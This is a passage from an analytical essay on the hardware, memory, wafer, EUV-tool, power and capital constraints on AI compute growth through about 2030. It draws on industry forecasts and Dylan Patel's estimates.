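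All the data has to enter through the edges of the die, and a single die can measure at most 26 by 33 millimeters. Designers often use two edges for memory and the other two for links to other chips. An HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimeters of edge and has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. The same length of edge has room for 64 to 128 DDR5 connections at up to 8 billion bits a second each, for a total of up to 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. HBM4 provides about 200 gigabytes a second per millimeter of edge, compared with 5 to 11 for DDR5.

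Suppose a chip has to read 200 gigabytes of weights for each step. With eight HBM4 stacks, this takes about 10 milliseconds. With DDR5 along the same edges, it takes at least 200 milliseconds, so the chip spends most of its time waiting. Serving more users at once would make better use of each read, but the chip would then also have to read more stored text.

HBM provides more bandwidth than DDR5 for the wafer area it uses. According to Tom's Hardware, one HBM3E die can supply 256 gigabytes a second and one DDR5 die about 8. If the dies hold the same amount of data, HBM provides about 32 times the bandwidth for three times the wafer area.

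Patel also doubted that customers want slow models. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of Opus 4.6 to a quarter or a fifth by running it at half speed on existing chips, yet it had not offered this. An agent that takes hours would take a day if it ran much more slowly, and the most valuable work is often urgent. His argument is weaker for work that can wait, but even there, companies can save a lot by running models more slowly on HBM chips before they need a different kind of chip.

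GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, is a partial alternative. It needs about 1.7 times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. AI chips are already the main source of growth in GDDR7 demand, but output is limited because memory makers are using their advanced production lines for server memory instead.

### Memory supply in 2027

All three large memory makers had sold their 2027 DRAM and HBM capacity by August, according to DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026). At Samsung, customers had committed to all of the HBM, and five-year agreements covered 70% of ordinary DRAM and flash storage, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026). An AI company that wants more memory in 2027 will therefore have few uncommitted wafers to bid for.

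In August, TrendForce (2026) forecast that HBM shipments, measured in bits, would grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. HBM's share of all DRAM bits is forecast to rise from 9% to 13%, about 1.4-fold, which implies that total DRAM output would grow by only about 4% to 11%. These figures are rounded and come from separate forecasts, but they suggest that most of HBM's growth will come from taking a larger share of DRAM output. DRAMeXchange estimated in July that new factories would add little output before 2028.

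The number of AI chips may grow more slowly than the supply of HBM because each chip is using more of it. DRAMeXchange expects Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's GPU for 2027, to have 384 gigabytes of HBM, a third more than Rubin. If every AI chip's memory increased by a third, 50% to 60% more HBM would be enough for only 13% to 20% more chips. Nvidia can ship more GPUs by using stacks with fewer layers, which gives each GPU less memory. TrendForce expects the final design to depend partly on how many wafers memory makers provide.

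Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity grows and demand shifts (Chiang, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, 2026). TrendForce expects prices to keep rising, but by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of the year (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

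The most pessimistic supply forecast is in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), which cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. This is very unlikely to refer to total output, because TrendForce expected makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Han's figure may describe the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

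Some current demand may also come from stockpiling. PC makers kept buying in late 2026 because they expected shortages in 2027, and IDC found that some phone makers had raised production plans for the same reason. If these companies later draw on their stocks instead of buying more, the shortage could ease before new factories open.

### Packaging, circuit boards and optical parts

AI's share of advanced packaging is nearly as large as its share of HBM, but packaging has grown very differently. TSMC's CoWoS lines could process about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. These figures cover all CoWoS capacity, so the nearly fivefold increase is entirely output growth.

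TSMC could expand CoWoS capacity quickly because the wiring in a package is much coarser than the wiring in a processor, so CoWoS lines don't need EUV tools. Other companies can also do some of the packaging. TSMC has outsourced CoWoS steps to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s that it planned to sell in China. Amazon and Google have started using Intel's alternative, EMIB, for some of their AI chips.

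In March SemiAnalysis described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still tight in July, with demand spilling over to other suppliers. It remained tight in September. Even so, packaging may not be the main limit on AI chips. TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make, because extra packaging lines would sit idle. The lines can therefore be full even when processor wafers are scarcer.

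HBM needs its own packaging step, in which memory makers stack and connect the dies. Sean reports that this stacking capacity is growing far more slowly than HBM prices. A memory maker that moves DRAM wafers from phones to HBM therefore also needs spare stacking capacity.

Shortages of smaller parts can also delay servers. In the fourth quarter of 2026, shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity kept memory makers from supplying the mix of server modules that customers wanted, according to 蘇. Suppliers of circuit boards and optical parts can add production lines without building a leading-edge chip factory, so shortages of these parts are more likely to delay AI servers than to limit their number for years. Optical links are a partial exception, because their newest signal-processing chips compete with GPUs for N3 wafers.

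## How fast total chip output can grow

Once AI companies can no longer take wafers and memory from other buyers, the compute they add each year can grow only as fast as total wafer output multiplied by compute per wafer. That product will probably grow 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold a year, whereas the compute added each year has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Processor wafers

Epoch AI estimates that output of leading-edge wafers rose about 50% in 2025 and will reach 5.2 million wafers in 2026, which would be a further rise of about 37%. If factories could keep up that pace, growth in AI compute would slow much less when AI companies' share of wafer output stopped rising.

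However, some of this growth came from sources that run out, such as spare capacity. TSMC's factories (fabs) ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so filling the rest would add less than 4%. TSMC is also using equipment from its 7 nm lines to support newer processes, which adds leading-edge wafers only until that equipment runs out. Converting 5 nm tools to N3 doesn't raise the total at 5 nm and below. The wafer estimates also depend on assumed prices, so a price increase could look like extra output. But most of the growth was probably real, because S&P Global found that TSMC's average wafer price was lower than analysts expected and that volume drove the strong quarter.

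SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, forecast much slower growth in June 2025. It expected capacity at 7 nm and below to rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year, twice the rate for the whole industry. This capacity includes far more than the wafers that suit AI chips. The 2024 figure equals about 10 million wafers a year, four times what Epoch AI counted at 3 nm and 5 nm that year. The rest presumably includes 7 nm lines, other manufacturers and idle capacity. Capacity for the newest processes can grow faster than this total, partly by replacing older ones.

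The 14% forecast is probably too low now, because chipmakers have raised their spending plans. In April, SEMI (2026) expected spending on equipment for fabs that use 300 mm wafers to reach $133 billion in 2026 and $172 billion in 2029. By October, it had raised those forecasts to $149 billion and $227 billion, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). The 2029 forecast rose 32% in six months. If the growth rate of advanced capacity rose by the same proportion, it would be about 18% a year instead of 14%.

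Wafer output grows more slowly than spending on chipmaking equipment. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) forecasts that equipment spending will rise 29% in 2026 and 14% in 2027, while total chip capacity will grow by only 5% and 6%. New tools take time to enter production, and many of them upgrade existing lines. Newer processes also need more steps per wafer. Prices are rising too, and TSMC's executives acknowledged in October that they were paying more for tools, materials and labor, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026).

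TSMC's plans matter most, since it makes about 90% of leading-edge wafers. The company raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with 70% to 80% of it for advanced processes. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average about $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion. If TSMC spent $75 billion in both 2027 and 2028, its total for 2026 through 2028 would be about $212 billion, roughly twice the $100 billion that SemiAnalysis counted for the previous three years.

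TSMC is working on about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张's account of the October earnings call in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Some of them will package chips rather than make wafers. TSMC doesn't normally expand a process after it reaches its planned capacity, but it is making an exception for N3.

| New N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
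| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027 and to start volume production on its next process, A14, in 2028.

These plans imply slower growth in 2027 than in 2026. World output at 5 nm and below would rise by about 12% to 17% if TSMC's N2 sales grew by 0.4 to 0.7 million wafers, from roughly 0.3 million in 2026, and the two N3 fabs opening partway through 2027 added another 0.2 million. Growth could pick up in 2028 and 2029 as more of the 20 fabs open, but many will still be increasing production.

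### Memory wafers

Memory makers plan to add even less capacity in the short run. SEMI (2026) expects world capacity for making memory on 300 mm wafers to grow from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, or about 2%. These figures include flash storage as well as DRAM.

Jennifer Read reports in *SEMI Projects 300mm Memory Equipment Investment to Surpass $50 Billion in 2026* that DRAM makers are spending 29% more on equipment in 2026, for a total of $37 billion, so lack of money isn't limiting output. But much of the new equipment is for converting lines to denser DRAM and to HBM, which need more steps per wafer. Denser DRAM does yield more bits per wafer. TrendForce's forecasts imply that total DRAM output in bits will grow by 4% to 11% in 2027. If DRAM capacity grows by 2%, the other 2% to 8% comes from higher output per wafer.

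Memory output should grow faster after that. SEMI expects yearly spending on memory equipment to rise from $57 billion in 2027 to almost $80 billion in 2029. As a rough guess, new fabs and denser chips might together increase DRAM output by 10% to 20% a year from 2028.

### From cleanrooms to tools

Patel expects the main limit on AI chips to move down the supply chain over the next few years. Packaging, power and data centers have been bottlenecks, but companies can expand them fairly quickly. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. A fab takes two to three years to build, so the cleanrooms available in 2026 and 2027 depend largely on what chipmakers decided to build in 2024.

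Chipmakers are now building many more fabs. Spending on the construction of 300 mm fabs is set to rise from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $63.3 billion in 2027 and $68.4 billion in 2028 (박, 2026, *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*). Companies will open 13 new fabs or production lines in 2026 and 23 in 2027, and break ground on another 38 over the two years. The cleanroom shortage should therefore ease from about 2028.

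SEMI's longer-term fab count gives less reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. Han (2026) reports in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* that companies have nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030, and that SEMI expects them to plan another 50 for 2030 to 2035. The second number may be lower only because few companies have planned that far ahead. Fabs also vary greatly in size, so neither count measures future wafer output.

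Once there are enough cleanrooms, chipmakers need tools to fill them. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that advanced chipmaking equipment was already in short supply and that toolmakers blamed parts shortages (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with its suppliers well in advance, but in October it again described tool supply as tight. As the largest customer, TSMC may get the tools it needs even when smaller chipmakers have to wait.

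### How many gigawatts can EUV tools support?

Patel expects ASML's EUV tools to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He counts exposures to estimate how much AI capacity the tools could support.

An EUV tool shines light through a mask, which works like a stencil, and prints the pattern across the wafer one section at a time. Each pass over a whole wafer counts as one exposure. An N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of which need EUV. Supplying 1 GW of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel puts the total at about 2 million, which implies four or five exposures per DRAM wafer.

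A tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 exposures a year. Dividing the 2 million exposures needed per gigawatt by this gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools at the start of 2026. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade. The table starts from the middle of his range and assumes that annual production rises steadily after 2027.

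| Year | New EUV tools | Tools at year-end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 25% |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 23% |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 20% |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 18% |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 17% |

About 700 tools could make enough chips for 200 GW a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of the tools. Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029, which would take another half. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, which would bring the total above 200 GW a year.

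Most of the growth to 200 GW would come from AI taking a larger share of chip production. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, which would need 70 tools, or 23% of the average number in use that year. Reaching 200 GW would be a tenfold increase. Growth in the number of tools would supply a factor of only about 2.3, so AI's share of their output would have to rise more than fourfold. If other countries are included, AI's present share is larger and has less room to grow.

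Patel's inputs are round numbers, and he deliberately leaves out improvements in the tools. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year in 2030 if AI uses every tool |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 200 |
| Tools delivered in 2030 don't contribute until 2031 | 173 |
| Each N3 wafer needs 25 exposures instead of 20 | 177 |
| ASML makes 120 tools in 2030 instead of 100 | 213 |
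| Tools made from 2026 on are 50% faster | 263 |
| Tools made from 2026 on are twice as fast | 324 |

The speed of new tools makes the biggest difference. ASML has more than doubled its tools' performance since the first models, mainly by making them faster and aligning layers more accurately. It is also trying to raise the light source's power from about 500 watts to 1,000. If new tools ran 50% faster, the limit in 2030 would be about 260 GW, so 200 GW is better treated as a cautious estimate than a ceiling. Finer processes may offset part of the gain by needing more EUV layers. High-NA EUV, a newer type of tool, prints finer patterns and might replace several exposures with one, but TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until 2030.

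A moderate increase in ASML's production would matter less by 2030 than in later years, because most of the tools in use in 2030 will be several years old. If production stayed at 100 tools a year, the number in use would grow by 14% in 2031 and only 11% in 2033, even if none wore out.

Chipmakers would gladly pay for more tools, since the 3.5 tools that support a gigawatt of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion. ASML struggles to make more because it depends on thousands of suppliers, some of which do work that few people can do. The tool's light source produces EUV light by hitting each droplet of molten tin with a laser three times. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide this light, about 18 per tool, by stacking extremely thin and nearly perfect layers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss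 do this work. ASML also has to assemble and test each tool in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and put it together again, which takes many months.

Patel also blames suppliers' caution. Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than OpenAI and Anthropic want, and each supplier further down the chain plans for fewer still, because suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly. They could quickly become less cautious if they were convinced that demand would last. But they would still need years to train specialists and expand production, so a change of mind in 2027 would have little effect on the number of tools before about 2030.

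### Compute per wafer

Chip companies can also add compute by getting more of it from each wafer. Past gains came from denser manufacturing processes, better chip designs and number formats with fewer bits, and some of these have more room left to improve than others.

Nvidia's GPU dies are all close to the largest size that lithography tools can print, so arithmetic per die is a good guide to arithmetic per wafer. The figures below are for 16-bit numbers and come from Patel, except the B200's, which comes from its H100e rating.

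| GPU | First large sales | Process | Trillion 16-bit operations a second per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm family | About 1,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm family | About 1,250 |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3 | About 2,500 |

Arithmetic per die grew eightfold in six years, or 1.41-fold a year. Since the H100, it has grown only 1.26-fold a year. Dean's estimate of 1.35-fold lies between these rates.

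New processes now contribute fairly little to growth. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area than N2. A14 should enter volume production about two and a half years after N2 did, so density adds about 7% a year. TSMC also promises 10% to 15% higher speed at the same power. A designer who used both improvements would gain 11% to 13% a year, but the die would draw more electricity because it has more transistors. The next version, A13, is due in 2029 and reduces die area by about 6%. TSMC expects similar progress to continue, but each new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production.

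The B200 uses the same process family as the H100, so comparing them shows how much design can add. The B200 does about 27% more arithmetic per die after two years, or roughly 12% a year. Better memory and links between chips brought much larger gains for some uses, but H100e doesn't measure them. Design gains also become harder to find once arithmetic units fill most of a die, because a designer can't add many more without a denser process.

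Using shorter numbers has been the easiest way to get more operations from a chip. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a circuit of a given size can perform. Nvidia's move from 16 bits with the A100 to 4 bits with Rubin could therefore have multiplied operations by as much as 1.26 a year over six years, on top of the growth in the table. At most two more halvings remain, from 4 bits (16 possible values) to 2 bits (four) and then 1 bit (two), and developers may not be able to use even those without making their models worse. H100e already leaves out the benefit of going below 8 bits.

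Raising yield, the share of dies that work, also increases chip output, but yield can't exceed 100%. Going from 70% to 90% would provide a one-time increase of 29%.

If better manufacturing processes add 7% to 12% a year and better chip design adds 5% to 13%, compute per wafer would grow 12% to 27% a year. Dean's figure of 35% is possible for a few more years, especially while developers are adopting newer chips and number formats with fewer bits, but it is probably too high for the 2030s.

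### A range for long-run growth

The table combines these estimates. The low case for wafers is close to the growth in EUV tools if ASML's production levels off in the early 2030s. The high case matches both the growth in EUV tools in 2026 and Davidson's estimate of what an all-out effort could achieve.

| | Low | Central | High | Additions since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in wafers | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.25 | |
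| Yearly growth in compute per wafer | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.35 | |
| Yearly growth in compute added | 1.23 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| Growth over five years | 2.8-fold | 6-fold | 14-fold | 98-fold |
| Time to double | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |

The high case is almost the same as Dean's projection for the years after 2027. It is less likely than it may seem, because denser processes usually need more steps per wafer, so the same tools can make fewer wafers.

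TSMC's forecast supports a large slowdown. According to AlphaSense, the company expects its AI accelerator business to grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s percent from 2024 to 2029, or about 9.5-fold in total. If this business grew as fast as AI's use of wafers in 2025 and 2026, about 1.85-fold a year, it would then need to grow only about 1.4-fold a year through 2029 to meet the forecast. That growth would still include gains in AI's share of chip output and any price increases. TSMC has also said demand will likely exceed this forecast, so the company may raise it.

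Memory could keep growth near the low case. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Rubin has 288 gigabytes and, by Patel's 16-bit figure, does the work of about five H100s, so it has about 58 gigabytes for each H100's worth of arithmetic. This ratio has fallen by about 8% a year. If it kept falling at that rate and DRAM output grew by 10% to 20% a year, memory would support only 1.19-fold to 1.30-fold growth in AI compute a year once AI's share of DRAM stopped rising. The central case therefore assumes that memory makers will expand faster than this or that designers will find ways to use less memory. Memory makers will probably expand faster eventually because memory is so profitable, but new DRAM fabs also need EUV tools.

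### Samsung, Intel, Terafab and China

Other companies could increase total output, but they start from a low base. If TSMC's rivals doubled their leading-edge production in three years, from about 0.5 million wafers to 1 million, this would add only about 3 percentage points a year to world growth. Samsung has large memory profits to invest and Intel has support from the US government, but neither has come close to TSMC in contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips. Wei told reporters that Samsung's aim of catching up within ten years was "totally a pipe dream", and that Samsung had the same goal 20 years ago. Wei is not a neutral judge, but TSMC's market share supports his view so far.

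Musk has talked of making a million wafers a month at Terafab, his planned chip factory. That is more than twice the world's present output at 5 nm and below. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, as N3 wafers do, the factory would need about 400 EUV tools. ASML is on course to make only about 430 for all its customers from 2026 to 2030.

TSMC may run part of the project. Wei confirmed in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. Such a deal could provide cleanrooms and money, and would avoid the years of failed production that a new chipmaker would probably go through.

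A new chipmaker adds most to total output while cleanrooms are scarce. Once EUV tools are the limit, every tool Terafab, Samsung or Intel buys is one TSMC can't have, and total output rises only if the extra orders lead ASML and its suppliers to expand.

China is the main exception, because it is trying to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on ASML. Its factories still use ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography tools, which can make 7 nm chips by exposing some layers several times. Patel expects China to make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, although he calls this number "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds of DUV tools a year.

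Patel also expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037. Until then, it would need far more wafers for the same compute. An A100-class die on 7 nm does an eighth as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Rubin die, although a more modern 7 nm design would narrow the gap.

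Chinese production is therefore unlikely to raise growth in world chip output much before 2030, but it could by 2035. Patel thinks China could overtake the United States and its allies in chipmaking if AI takes that long to become highly capable.

### Could AI speed up chipmaking?

AI could analyze defects, plan factories and design chips much faster than people do. But this probably wouldn't produce many more wafers, at least at first, because much of the work of building fabs and making chips is physical and takes a fixed time. The concrete in a new fab needs weeks to reach full strength. A wafer takes months to pass through a leading-edge fab, so an engineer who changes one step has to wait to see how it affects the finished chips. Simulation can't replace most of these tests, because a small change early in the process can unpredictably cause defects hundreds of steps later. Robots wouldn't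 increase output much, because modern fabs already automate almost everything except repairs.

Even if AI sped up the growth of advanced capacity by 20% to 30%, SEMI's figure of 14% a year would rise to only about 17% or 18%. AI seems best suited to finding improvements in yield, but these are also limited. Raising yields from 70% to 90% would increase output by 29%, which would add about 5% a year if it took five years, and nothing after that.

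This argument is convincing for the next two or three years, but weaker over a longer period. Physical steps limit how fast a company can build one fab, but it can still build more fabs at the same time. TSMC went from building four or five at once to about 20 without speeding up those steps. The number of fabs under construction depends on money, tools and skilled people, and AI could help with all of them, for example by training technicians or helping ASML's suppliers make fewer defective mirrors. The delays would still add up, because a supplier has to expand before ASML can make more tools, and chipmakers then have to install them. An AI system that became capable enough in 2027 could have little effect on wafer output before 2030.

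AI could raise compute per wafer sooner than wafer output, because engineers do most chip design on computers and TSMC can make better designs in its existing fabs. If AI helped designers raise growth in compute per wafer from 1.22-fold to 1.4-fold a year, while wafer output still grew 1.18-fold, the compute added each year would grow 1.65-fold, close to the high case. This would require no EUV tools beyond those needed for the growth in wafer output.

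## Electric power and capital as limits

Higher chip output increases AI compute only if data centers can power the new chips and someone can pay for them. Over the next two years, the supply of wafers and memory is likely to limit growth before electricity or money does. Further ahead, money looks like a tighter limit than electricity, because using all the world's EUV tools for AI in 2030 would require spending about $10 trillion a year on data centers.

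### How much power AI uses and adds

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by their maximum power draw, and then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. Actual power use is probably somewhat lower, since chips don't all run at full power at once.

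Patel expected the United States to add 20 GW in 2026, counting only the power that servers draw. A data center needs 20% to 30% more for cooling and losses. Over 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, so his figure implies at most 29 GW of servers worldwide, or about 36 GW for whole data centers.

An estimate based on chip sales gives a similar result. If annual additions of compute grew 2.5-fold from 13 million H100e in 2025, the world would add about 33 million in 2026. At 2 H100e per kilowatt, the new chips would draw about 16 GW, and their data centers would draw 33 to 41 GW. AI's power capacity would therefore more than double in one year.

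The longer trend is also roughly a doubling each year. SemiAnalysis forecast that AI's power demand in the United States would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to more than 28 GW by 2026. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) called this forecast very accurate in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

AI used only about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data, using figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, three times as much as in 2025. That is an average of 53 GW, which looks too low because AI data centers could have about 66 GW of capacity by the end of 2026 and would average 46 GW even if they ran at 70% of it.

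Because AI uses only a small share of total electricity, it can expand that share far more than its share of wafers or memory. The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular site by the time the chips arrive.

### Power taken from other uses

Some of the power can come from existing plants. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest summer days, so much of it sits idle the rest of the year. Patel argues that if batteries or rarely used backup plants covered the peaks, data centers could use about 20% of the US grid, or roughly 200 GW.

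*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a smaller figure of 76 GW of spare capacity, which data centers could draw on if they partly shut down at peak times and cut their energy use over the year by 0.25%. They would lose as much computing as in 22 hours of complete shutdown, which seems a small loss. But Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy, and Patel concedes that the regulatory changes would be difficult.

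Using spare grid capacity means taking a larger share of existing supply, which can happen only once. Patel's 20 GW of servers need about 25 GW of power. If the US added that much every year, the 76 GW of spare capacity would last three years, or two if additions doubled annually.

AI companies also take over sites that already have power. Three of the five data center projects that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic belong to TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which started out as Bitcoin miners. These three projects provide 0.83 GW of the 1.43 GW total. xAI put its first Colossus data center in an idle appliance factory in Memphis, close to a gas line. Such sites save years of waiting for permits and grid connections, but their number is limited.

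A large gas turbine adds generating capacity whoever buys it. But until turbine makers expand, if an AI company gets a turbine that a utility would otherwise have bought, the utility loses that capacity. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi can together make about 60 GW of large turbines a year, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Patel's interviewer recalled. By July, GE Vernova alone had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

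Data centers may already be raising electricity prices for other users. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts.

### Can on-site power plants keep up?

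Grid connections are the main reason to doubt that power can keep pace with chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* reports that companies have asked to connect tens of gigawatts in Texas but have received approval for just over 1 GW. Quartz (2026) reports that 451 Research expects US data centers' demand for grid power to grow from 75.8 GW in 2026 to 134.4 GW in 2030. That growth averages about 15 GW a year, well below the 25 GW that Patel's estimate for 2026 requires.

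Patel expects companies to make up the difference with power plants at the data centers, known as behind-the-meter generation. They can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries instead of waiting for the three makers of the largest turbines. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone, and he thinks each type of source could provide tens of gigawatts.

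Many of these options are inefficient, but AI companies can afford them. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centers could pay up to $3,500. The extra $2,000 adds $2 billion per gigawatt, or about 4% of the cost of an AI data center. Even if electricity prices doubled, the cost of running an H100 would rise only from $1.40 an hour to $1.50.

*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data center capacity the United States adds each year will have on-site power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) found that manufacturers had firm orders for 75 GW of on-site equipment by September. Patel had spoken in March of "hundreds of gigawatts" of orders, so many of those were probably not binding.

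Each gigawatt of generators also supports less than a gigawatt of servers. The largest US grid operator plans for about 20% more capacity than peak demand and assumes turbines run at 90% of their rating. If on-site plants need similar margins, and cooling and losses add 25% to the servers' power demand, each gigawatt of servers needs about 1.7 GW of generators. The 75 GW of generators on order would then support about 45 GW of servers, roughly two years of US additions at the 2026 rate.

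Air pollution permits can also delay on-site power plants. In Memphis, xAI used gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. Patel says the Trump administration has made permits much easier to get, and that companies can avoid many of these problems by building in remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico.

Patel takes the shortage of workers more seriously. The 1.2 GW data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it at its peak. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and factories in Asia to assemble entire rows of servers with their power and cooling so that fewer people have to work on site.

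Patel is probably right that power will not stop growth in the next two or three years. Most of the evidence against him concerns the grid, which companies can avoid relying on by building power plants on site. This is expensive but proven, and xAI used it to power a 140 MW data center in 122 days. Late deliveries will still hold back some companies. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

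His case is much weaker for the 200 GW a year that EUV tools could support in 2030. At 1.7 GW of generators per gigawatt, that would take about 330 GW of new generation each year, a third of the US grid. But AI will need that much only if its share of chip production keeps rising rapidly. Once its share stops rising, power additions would grow about as fast as wafer output, 10% to 25% a year, because arithmetic per watt has been improving about as fast as arithmetic per wafer.

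### What a gigawatt costs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The table lists several projects that can be used to check this figure. The first is Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes as a $500 billion project.

| Project | Cost | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
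| Stargate (planned) | $500 billion | Over 9 GW | Up to $56 billion |
| Anthropic's leased TPU systems and data centers | $34.5 billion for TPUs, $15.2 billion for buildings | Just over 1 GW of TPUs, 1.43 GW of buildings | About $45 billion |
| Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana | $35 billion | 1.1 GW | $32 billion |

The figures for Anthropic cover only debt, so the full cost is somewhat higher. New Carlisle is cheaper mainly because it uses Amazon's own chips. For Nvidia systems, $50 billion is a reasonable estimate.

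### How AI spending used up the cloud companies' cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's capex also equaled 84% of the four companies' total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. If they spend what they expect in 2026, their capex will have grown about 70% a year since 2024.

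IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75% of this money goes to AI. It also forecast that the four companies and Oracle together would spend only a little over $600 billion, which shows how quickly expectations have changed.

None of the four companies has given a capital spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Meta says it will keep investing aggressively. Fitzgerald considers a combined $1 trillion likely, which would be growth of 37%, while Yicai reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, which would be growth of 78%. It is therefore unclear whether spending growth will slow.

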